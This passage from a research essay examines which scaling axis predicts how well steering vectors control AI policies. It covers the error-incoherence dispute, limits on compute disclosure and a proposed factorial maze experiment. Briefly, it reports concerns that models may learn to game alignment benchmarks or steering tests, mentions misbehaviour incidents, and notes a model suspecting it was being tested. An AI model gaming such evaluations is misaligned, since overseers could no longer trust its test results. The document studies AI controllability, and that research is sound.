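Near the compute-efficient frontier, matching policies on performance gives the same answer as matching them on compute, so it doesn't avoid the problem. On a graph of log E against log N, policies with equal compute lie on a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees, and policies with equal performance lie on a curve. At an efficient point, no other network size reaches the same performance with less compute, so the curve can't pass below the line. The two touch at that point, and a smooth curve that touches a line without crossing it has the same slope there.

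The scaling law for intrinsic performance gives the same result. Along a curve of equal performance, the slope is

d(log E)/d(log N) = −α_N(N_c/N)^(α_N) / [α_E(E_c/E)^(α_E)]

The condition for the best network size, derived in the previous section, makes the numerator and denominator of this fraction equal, so the slope is −1, as on the line of equal compute. Near the frontier, size therefore trades against experience at the same rate whether a researcher compares equally good policies or policies trained with equal compute. In the original example, both comparisons would give +7.

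Further from the frontier, the two diverge. In the StarPilot pair from the previous section, the larger network reached the target performance after 40 million steps, while a network a quarter of its size needed 97 million. With the original invented slopes, the larger network scores about 2.4 points higher because of its size and another 1.2 points higher because of its shorter training. Together, these differences amount to 5.9 points per tenfold increase in N, which is between the values for fixed experience and fixed compute.

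A developer who scales up along the frontier with p = 0.40 would still see control decline slightly, by 0.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. A study that compares policies of equal performance around the same frontier could correctly report that larger networks are much easier to control. The trends differ because larger networks get more experience along the frontier but less when performance is held fixed.

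### Error-incoherence

The most detailed measured case of such a reversal concerns the consistency of language models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in scattered ways. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts. Bias is the systematic part, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is

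variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure is variance summed over all the questions, divided by total error summed over the same questions, with at least 30 samples per question from each model. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its errors have no systematic part.

This measures how consistent errors are and doesn't involve steering. The consistency of a model's errors might not predict how reliably it responds to a steering vector. The study is useful here because it shows how the choice of axis can reverse a trend in real data.

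Error-incoherence showed its clearest trend with length. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included graduate-level science and AI safety questions. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned, and error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, it rose with the number of actions. Among the Qwen3 models, both the level of error-incoherence and its rate of increase with reasoning length were nearly the same at every model size.

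Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain that trend. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in the two groups.

The trend in error-incoherence with model size was mixed. Questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were grouped by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As Qwen3 models grew to that size, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest group, but the data were noisy. Gemma 3 models also trended upwards on the hardest questions, while Llama 3 models did not.

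Both squared bias and variance shrank as the models grew, even on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can still rise if variance shrinks more slowly than squared bias. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a larger model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.2. Total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

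Hägele and colleagues saw this more clearly in a toy experiment. They trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks got larger, the bias in their final positions fell much faster than the variance. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps at every size, which fits the pattern in the language models. However, a toy task with one simple objective is weak evidence about language models.

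### Natural and imposed length

The sign of the length effect depended on whether reasoning length varied naturally or was changed through the reasoning budget. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its errors were more incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, and accuracy improved.

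An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of attempts at a question go smoothly, take 2,000 tokens and nearly always end in the same answer. The other 30% get stuck, take 8,000 tokens and end in scattered answers. Long attempts are much less consistent than short ones. If a larger budget lets a third of the stuck attempts recover, only 20% of attempts end in scattered answers, and the model becomes more consistent overall. Getting stuck made attempts both longer and less consistent, so a researcher who compared long and short attempts would wrongly expect a larger budget to make the model less consistent.

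Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help by giving models more chance to backtrack and correct errors. They also averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, another way to use more computation on a question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* proposes a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can support more. The extra scatter would then be a property of the questions, whatever model answered them. The results with larger budgets are some evidence against this, since longer arguments should have raised error-incoherence there too. They don't rule it out, because a larger budget could also help the model check its work, partly canceling the effect.

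In other studies, the effect of imposed reasoning depends on what the researchers measured. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. Long reasoning made their answers more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases of a question. But in the MathIF experiments described earlier, forcing a model to keep reasoning made it follow fewer instructions. Longer reasoning may therefore improve consistency while weakening control, so a study of one can't replace a study of the other.

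### The dispute over the size trend

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. RobertM points out that for Gemma 3 it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest, and says the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three settings showed a robust rise. These were the toy optimiser and a small survey in which some people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Results for the third setting, the language models, were mixed. Sohl-Dickstein also conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. The revised post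 by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a fair description of the data. Both sides accept that the study found a rise with length, but they disagree about what it implies for future systems.

RobertM's other main objection was to the measure's original name, "incoherence", which suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, but it scores almost 1. Another of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

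A comment on the post points out that the best strategy in some games is random. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that picks each move with probability one third can't be exploited, but its choices vary as much as possible. A researcher who measured consistency in such a game could mistake good play for poor control.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went further and scored the original data in other ways. They show that for single-letter answers, error-incoherence is roughly

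(answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (wrong answers)

A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, because all of its mistakes differ from its usual answer. If it instead gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once, it scores 0.125, although its answers vary just as much.

This can make a more consistent model look less consistent. Suppose a small model makes ten attempts at each of ten questions. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and answers each of the other five correctly in six attempts out of ten. Of its 70 wrong answers, 20 are unusual, so it scores 0.29. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question, always answers four correctly, and answers each of the other five correctly in nine attempts out of ten. It gives only 5 unusual answers, but because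 it gives only 15 wrong answers in total, its score rises to 0.33.

Hägele and colleagues report similar results with a version of the measure based on squared differences, but that version can also depend on accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly a fraction q of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its variance is 2q(1 − q) and its total error is 2(1 − q). Its error-incoherence is therefore q, which is its accuracy on that question.

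Graham and colleagues compared the original measure with four others on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. The table shows how each measure changed from a family's smallest model to its largest.

| Measure | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | Rose | Rose | No rise |
| Entropy of the answers (how widely they spread) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| How often two attempts disagree | Fell | Fell | Fell |
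| How often an attempt differs from the most common answer | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| How often the model misses a question it usually gets right | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The four alternatives also fell as model size increased on the graduate-level science questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* used another measure and found a trend in the same direction, with larger Qwen3 models giving more consistent answers across paraphrases.

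The size trend for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 therefore changes sign with the metric, even though the models and answers are the same. Graham and colleagues show that better accuracy alone can raise error-incoherence. But on the easy questions, error-incoherence fell while the models improved, perhaps because the few remaining mistakes were ones that the larger models made every time.

Predicting how often a model will behave unpredictably requires the rate at which its answers vary, which fell with size. Error-incoherence is closer to a measure of whether a given failure was likely to be random, which may be more useful to someone investigating a failure that has already happened. The same choice of measure arises in steering, where the share of failures that look random could rise as policies grow, even while the number of random failures falls.

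Some of the evidence of a decline with size does not come from a ratio. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared language models with a stronger reference model at each point in their answers. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the variance-like share of the squared error rose from 31% to 49%. Larger models started their answers closer to the reference model but deteriorated more as the answer went on, so a study that scored only the first part of each answer could miss the decline.

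### Types of reversal

These cases fall into four types, which need different remedies.

| Type | A case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed axes | Control rises or falls with compute, depending on how size and experience grow | Varying size and experience separately |
| Interaction between axes | Error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions but not on the hardest | Repeating the size comparison at several levels of difficulty |
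| Selection of cases | Naturally long attempts are more incoherent, but larger budgets slightly reduce incoherence | Setting the length instead of observing it |
| Change of metric or dose | Error-incoherence rises with size while disagreement between attempts falls | Scoring the same outputs in several ways, and steering at several strengths |

More data on the same axis would not fix any of the four. A researcher who trained fifty more policies with N growing as C^0.40 would get a more precise estimate of the −0.2 slope in the invented example, but couldn't discover that the slope combines a gain of 4 points with a loss of 3. Discovering that would require policies with other combinations of size and experience.

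More data helps when results are noisy or cover too short a range. More questions or more model sizes could show whether error-incoherence on the hardest questions really rises in Qwen3. In Craftax, a wider range of compute budgets showed that the reversal between network sizes was a temporary exception to a regular trend.

An interaction can be hard to notice because each study is internally consistent. Suppose the 4-point benefit of a tenfold larger network applies at 10⁷ steps of experience and shrinks by 2 points with every tenfold increase in experience. The benefit is then 2 points at 10⁸ steps, zero at 10⁹ and −2 at 10¹⁰. Two teams that vary only network size, one at 10⁷ steps and the other at 10¹⁰, could get straight lines with opposite slopes. Reporting the number of steps would at least let readers see that the two experiments differ.

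Selection bias can also come from choosing which concepts to steer. Suppose a researcher tests 50 concepts on the smallest model, keeps the ten that steer best, and then tests those on larger models. Some of the ten did well partly by luck, so their average will tend to drop in the larger models even if size has no effect. Choosing the ten best on the largest model would instead tend to make steering appear to improve with size. Choosing the concepts before any steering test would remove this bias.

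A metric problem can take the least work to fix. Graham and colleagues needed no new answers from the models, because Hägele and colleagues had released their data. A dose problem usually requires new runs. Suppose a small policy responds to steering strengths of 1, 2 and 4 with effects of 20, 30 and 25 points, and a large one responds with 10, 25 and 40. The large policy looks less controllable at strength 1 and more controllable at strength 4. Similarly, moving a model from chat to an agent setting amplified steering at one strength and weakened it at another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes earlier research in which the vectors for certain concepts produced the opposite of the intended effect, so an average over concepts can depend on how many of these it includes.

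The conflicting size trends that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Billa found in Pythia could come from an interaction, selection or dose, and we can't yet tell which. Running both methods on both model families would show whether the method or the family changes the trend's sign.

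## Choosing an axis for a forecast and testing the choice

The right axis depends on how the result will be used. A researcher may want to explain why steering fails, a developer may want to forecast how the next model will respond, and a company may have to decide whether to deploy the system it already has.

### Explaining a mechanism

To explain a loss of control, a researcher should choose the axis that the proposed mechanism depends on. If steering vectors interfere less in wide networks because they overlap less, that axis is width, and parameter count is only a proxy for it. To support this choice, the researcher would need to widen networks without deepening them and show that the side effects of steering shrink as the measured overlap does.

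One possible argument for using reinforcement learning compute as the axis is that training sharpens existing preferences. If so, a vector's effect should shrink in probability as training continues but stay the same in log-odds. Testing whether conflicting rewards reduce controllability would require two environments that differ only in the conflict, such as Craftax with and without the locked first door.

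### Deciding whether to deploy one system

A scaling axis can help decide which systems need expensive tests, though a trend across other systems cannot replace testing the system itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using training compute this way. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a compute provider can verify it without revealing private details. But it is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of compute may pose few concerns.

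For the tests themselves, task horizon probably matters most, because a company can rarely run tests as long as the jobs it has in mind. Defenders of this axis would need to show that short tests predict long ones. They could test control over 10, 30 and 100 steps, write down a prediction for 300, and then run a few trials of that length. Measured performance is more useful when the company has several candidates that can all do the job.

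Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Models could also learn to game a steering test that a developer uses during training, so some of the tests should be withheld from the developer.

### Which future values a forecaster can know

A forecast needs both a trend and a future value for the axis variable, x. If control changes by b points per tenfold increase in x, an estimate of x that is wrong by a factor of k shifts the forecast by b × log₁₀ k points.

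For training compute, k can be large. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that outside estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, which is an error of 4.4 points at 3 points per tenfold increase. Developers have not directly reported training compute for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline, and almost none of those from the past year has even a rough outside estimate.

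| Axis | What an outsider can learn about the next generation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Little, for closed models | Developers often withhold it |
| RL compute | Occasional figures and rough estimates | Budgets can change with company policy |
| Environment complexity | Almost nothing | No common unit, and private environments |
| Task horizon | The length of the jobs people plan to assign | The training horizon is usually private |
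| Measured performance | The trend in published scores | Tests wear out, and the best models may be unreleased |

Performance looks like the easiest of these to forecast from outside, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure. Published scores can also lag behind a company's best internal model. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's in-house capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December 2026.

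An outsider could forecast control by extending the trend in performance and then using a curve of control against performance to estimate the expected level of control. This would capture any loss of control that comes with competence, but it would miss changes with other causes, such as a new training method that makes models harder to steer without changing their scores. Defenders of the performance axis would therefore need to show that equally capable models from different years respond to steering in the same way.

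### Better algorithms and the compute axis

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post that released those data, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and public estimates of their compute were typically too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs in any single run.

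A forecast based on training FLOPs alone can fail when control also depends on the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose control falls by 3 points for each tenfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training FLOPs multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Each year FLOPs double and algorithms become five times as efficient, so effective compute rises tenfold and control falls by 3 points. A forecaster who plots control against FLOPs alone sees a fall of 3 points per doubling, or about 10 per tenfold increase. The forecasts will be right as long as efficiency keeps rising fivefold with each doubling of FLOPs. If FLOPs stop growing while algorithms improve at the same rate, the forecaster will predict no change, but control will fall by about 2.1 points a year.

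Parameter count has the same weakness, because a better algorithm can improve a model without making it larger. Even effective compute may not be enough, because it treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more FLOPs. That equivalence may hold for test scores but not for steering.

Overestimates of past compute do less harm if they are all too high by the same factor. If every estimate is three times too high, the trend shifts sideways on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. Errors that grow over time change the slope. Suppose control fell by 6 points between two generations while true compute rose tenfold, but outsiders believed compute had risen a hundredfold. They would calculate a slope of −3 points per tenfold increase instead of −6, and a developer who relied on their figure would expect half the actual loss.

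A developer's statements about its plans may not help forecasters much. Anthropic told a commentator quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. A forecaster who took "much bigger" to mean more than 10²⁶ FLOPs would have been wrong about most of the Claude models released the following year.

### What developers disclose about reinforcement learning

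Reinforcement learning budgets are harder to forecast than total compute. Most public figures are of the kind described earlier, such as GPU-hours for one DeepSeek model or a "tenfold increase" between two OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but a company-wide allocation doesn't show how much reinforcement learning went into a particular model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, audited reports from every frontier developer, but its example categories (AI research, safety research and serving outside customers) wouldn't isolate reinforcement learning either.

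Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

Past growth in reinforcement learning compute is a poor guide to future growth. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that compute for reasoning training grew roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute that starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, the ratio for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would match a constant pretraining budget in four to seven months. After that, it could not keep growing so much faster than the total budget. Company policy also affects growth. Cotra notes that OpenAI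 and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved.

Epoch AI also argues against adding the two kinds of training together. Suppose a model uses 10²⁶ FLOPs of pretraining and 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. If that lowers control by 3 points, the slope against total compute is about 81 points per tenfold increase. That slope would give an absurd forecast for a model with ten times the pretraining.

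Pretraining loss is a possible substitute, because developers have begun to publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to compare models by this measure. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect what that training adds. The figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them from Kaplan's post, show how much it can miss:

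| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Any change in control between GPT-4o and o3 would look like a nearly vertical line on a plot against loss. Loss is more useful for describing a model before reinforcement learning, since Shen and colleagues found that loss at that point predicts how well the model does after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

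Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. A trend fitted to earlier models might then no longer hold. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. The audits didn't test steering, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to suspect it was being tested. But if a stronger base model makes a model easier to control and heavier reinforcement learning makes it harder, a forecast needs to include both factors.

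### A factorial experiment

Researchers can separate the effects of the axes by training small agents in a *factorial* experiment, which covers every combination of settings. They can't do this with commercial models, because the developers change everything at once. Four network sizes, three environment complexities, three training horizons and five random seeds make 180 runs, and four checkpoints from each run give 720 policies.

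The networks could have 0.25, 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, a range that includes the maze network from earlier. They should differ in width but not in depth, so that "layer 10" exists in all of them. Each run saves a checkpoint at 12.5, 50, 200 and 800 million steps. Parameters and steps both increase by factors of four, so some policies of different sizes have exactly equal compute. For instance, a network with 16 million parameters at 12.5 million steps has the same compute as one with 0.25 million parameters at 800 million steps.

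Every maze contains cheese, a gem and patches of water. Reaching the cheese or the gem earns a reward, and stepping in water brings a small penalty. The time limit forces the agent to choose between the cheese and the gem in none of the mazes in one version of the environment, half of them in another, and nine tenths in a third. This makes conflict between rewards the measure of complexity and leaves the map and the observations unchanged.

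To vary the training horizon, the designer lengthens the corridors without adding junctions, so that the average route to the nearer target takes 15, 30 or 60 steps. The designer also raises the discount rate γ with the length, from 0.99 to 0.995 and 0.9975. A reward at the end of an average route is then always worth 0.86 of its full value at the start, so longer routes don't give agents less reason to pursue it.

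Between them, Hilton and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues have already done much of the training half of this, but neither group steered its policies. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* covers another part, the effects of size and reinforcement learning on how well language models follow instructions.

### Steering every policy

Each policy gets two steering vectors, one that favours the cheese over the gem and one that favours dry routes. Researchers should build each vector twice, once by activation subtraction and once by policy gradient steering, since either method can fail on a policy that the other can steer. Random vectors serve as a control.

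The researchers search five layers and eight strengths for each vector, measuring strength by how far the vector moves the action probabilities. They keep the setting with the largest effect among those that lower the share of mazes in which the agent reaches any target by no more than 5 percentage points. They then score the chosen settings on new mazes. Repeating the process with limits of 2 and 10 points would show whether the trend depends on the 5-point limit.

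Researchers should also score each policy without retuning, using the layer and strength chosen for the smallest network at the same checkpoint. Within a run, they can even apply the first checkpoint's vector to later checkpoints.

To measure interference, they record separate rates for choosing cheese and avoiding water under four conditions: no vector, each vector alone, and both together. Each vector keeps its full strength in the pair, so dilution can't be mistaken for interference. They calculate interference using both log-odds and probability, and exclude any policy in which either vector has no effect alone.

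Every policy faces test routes of 15, 30, 60 and 120 steps, whatever it trained on, which keeps the training and test horizons apart.

These tests take little compute. Testing one vector-building method takes 24,000 attempts per policy, with 200 mazes for each setting in the search and 500 for each condition and route length in the final scoring. At 100 steps per attempt, testing all four checkpoints takes about 10 million steps, just over 1% of the run's training experience.

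### The regression and the held-out policies

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay fixed:

y = b₀ + b_N·n + b_E·e + b_K·k + b_H·h + b_T·t + (products of each pair) + u + error

Here y is the steering effect or the interference in log-odds, and n, e, h and t are the logarithms of network size, experience, training horizon and test length. The environment version k has no unit, so each version gets its own level instead of a slope. The products, such as n × e, are interaction terms. A negative coefficient on n × e means that extra size helps less, or hurts more, in policies with more experience. Each run has its own u, because four checkpoints of one run resemble each other and don't count as four independent results.

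Compute has no term of its own, because log C is n + e plus a constant. If b_N equals b_E and the interactions are negligible, compute captures everything that size and experience contribute. Performance is left out because it results from the other factors.

Before fitting any formulas, the researchers should set aside every policy from the largest networks or the last checkpoints. That leaves 405 policies for the fit and 315 for the test. The hardest 45 to predict are from the largest networks at their last checkpoint, which used 16 times as much compute as any policy in the fit. The researchers should then compare how well the single-axis formulas and the full regression predict the held-out results. Each single-axis formula uses one of size, compute, environment version, training horizon or unsteered score.

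### Results that would favour each axis

The decision rule has to be in place before training starts. One reasonable rule is that an axis suffices if its prediction error on the held-out policies is at most 10% larger than the full regression's and clearly smaller than the error from predicting the average for every policy.

| Axis | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Networks of one size steer equally well at every checkpoint, and the trend in size predicts the largest network |
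| RL compute | Policies with equal compute steer equally well, whatever mix of size and experience produced it |
| Environment complexity | The versions differ by more than any change in size or training can produce, and still differ between equally competent policies |
| Training horizon | Policies that learned on longer routes steer differently on the same test routes, even at equal competence |
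| Measured performance | Policies with the same unsteered score steer equally well, however they reached it |

Test length needs its own rule. Longer routes have more junctions where control can fail, so success over a whole route falls with length even if control at each junction stays the same. Length has a further effect only if control at each junction gets worse on longer routes.

An interaction that reverses a trend would be the clearest sign that no single axis is enough. For instance, larger networks might be easier to steer when rewards never conflict but harder to steer when they usually do. Steering and interference might also depend on different axes, and then a forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other. If even the full regression predicted the held-out policies badly, the trends themselves would be changing with scale, which would make them unreliable for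 forecasting systems thousands of times larger.

Five seeds are enough to measure the main trends but barely enough to measure the interactions. Suppose steering success varies across otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average difference between two network sizes then has a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin is about 10 points for how much that difference changes between two environments, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate interaction.

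### Weaknesses of the design

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the final policy of a shorter run. Hilton and colleagues note that each compute budget can need its own learning-rate schedule. Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size, the amount of experience behind each update, grew with compute C as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax. Compute rises 64-fold between the first and last checkpoints here, so the best batch size would grow three- to fivefold, and a fixed batch size can't suit both checkpoints. As a check, researchers could train separate runs that end at each of the three earlier budgets, using one environment and one horizon. This would take 60 short runs and add about 4% to the training compute.

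The 180 runs also don't include the search for good training settings. Zheng and colleagues tried 1,372 combinations of learning rate, batch size, network size and compute budget, not counting repeats. They used their small runs to predict good settings for larger ones. At ten times the largest budget used in the fit, the predicted settings reached 99% of the best return they found in StarPilot and 98% in Craftax.

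Horizon is still partly confounded with difficulty. An agent on 60-step routes completes about a quarter as many routes per million steps as one on 15-step routes, so it gets less practice at junctions. Comparing policies after equal numbers of completed routes would help separate the two, and so would a few runs that change γ but keep the mazes fixed, though neither would make a long corridor exactly as easy to learn as a short one.

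The most serious weakness is that small maze agents may not resemble language models, which have learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning starts. The experiment could show that an interaction is possible and worth looking for, but its slopes shouldn't go into a forecast for language models. Some of the runs that Khatri and colleagues used to compare training methods took 16,000 GPU-hours each. Repeating the full design on language models, with 180 runs of that length, would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, about seven times the compute of their whole study. A smaller version with two model sizes, two mixes of training problems, two limits on answer length and two seeds would need 16 runs and about 256,000 GPU-hours. It could test whether the largest interactions from the mazes also appear in language models, though with only two seeds it would detect only large effects.
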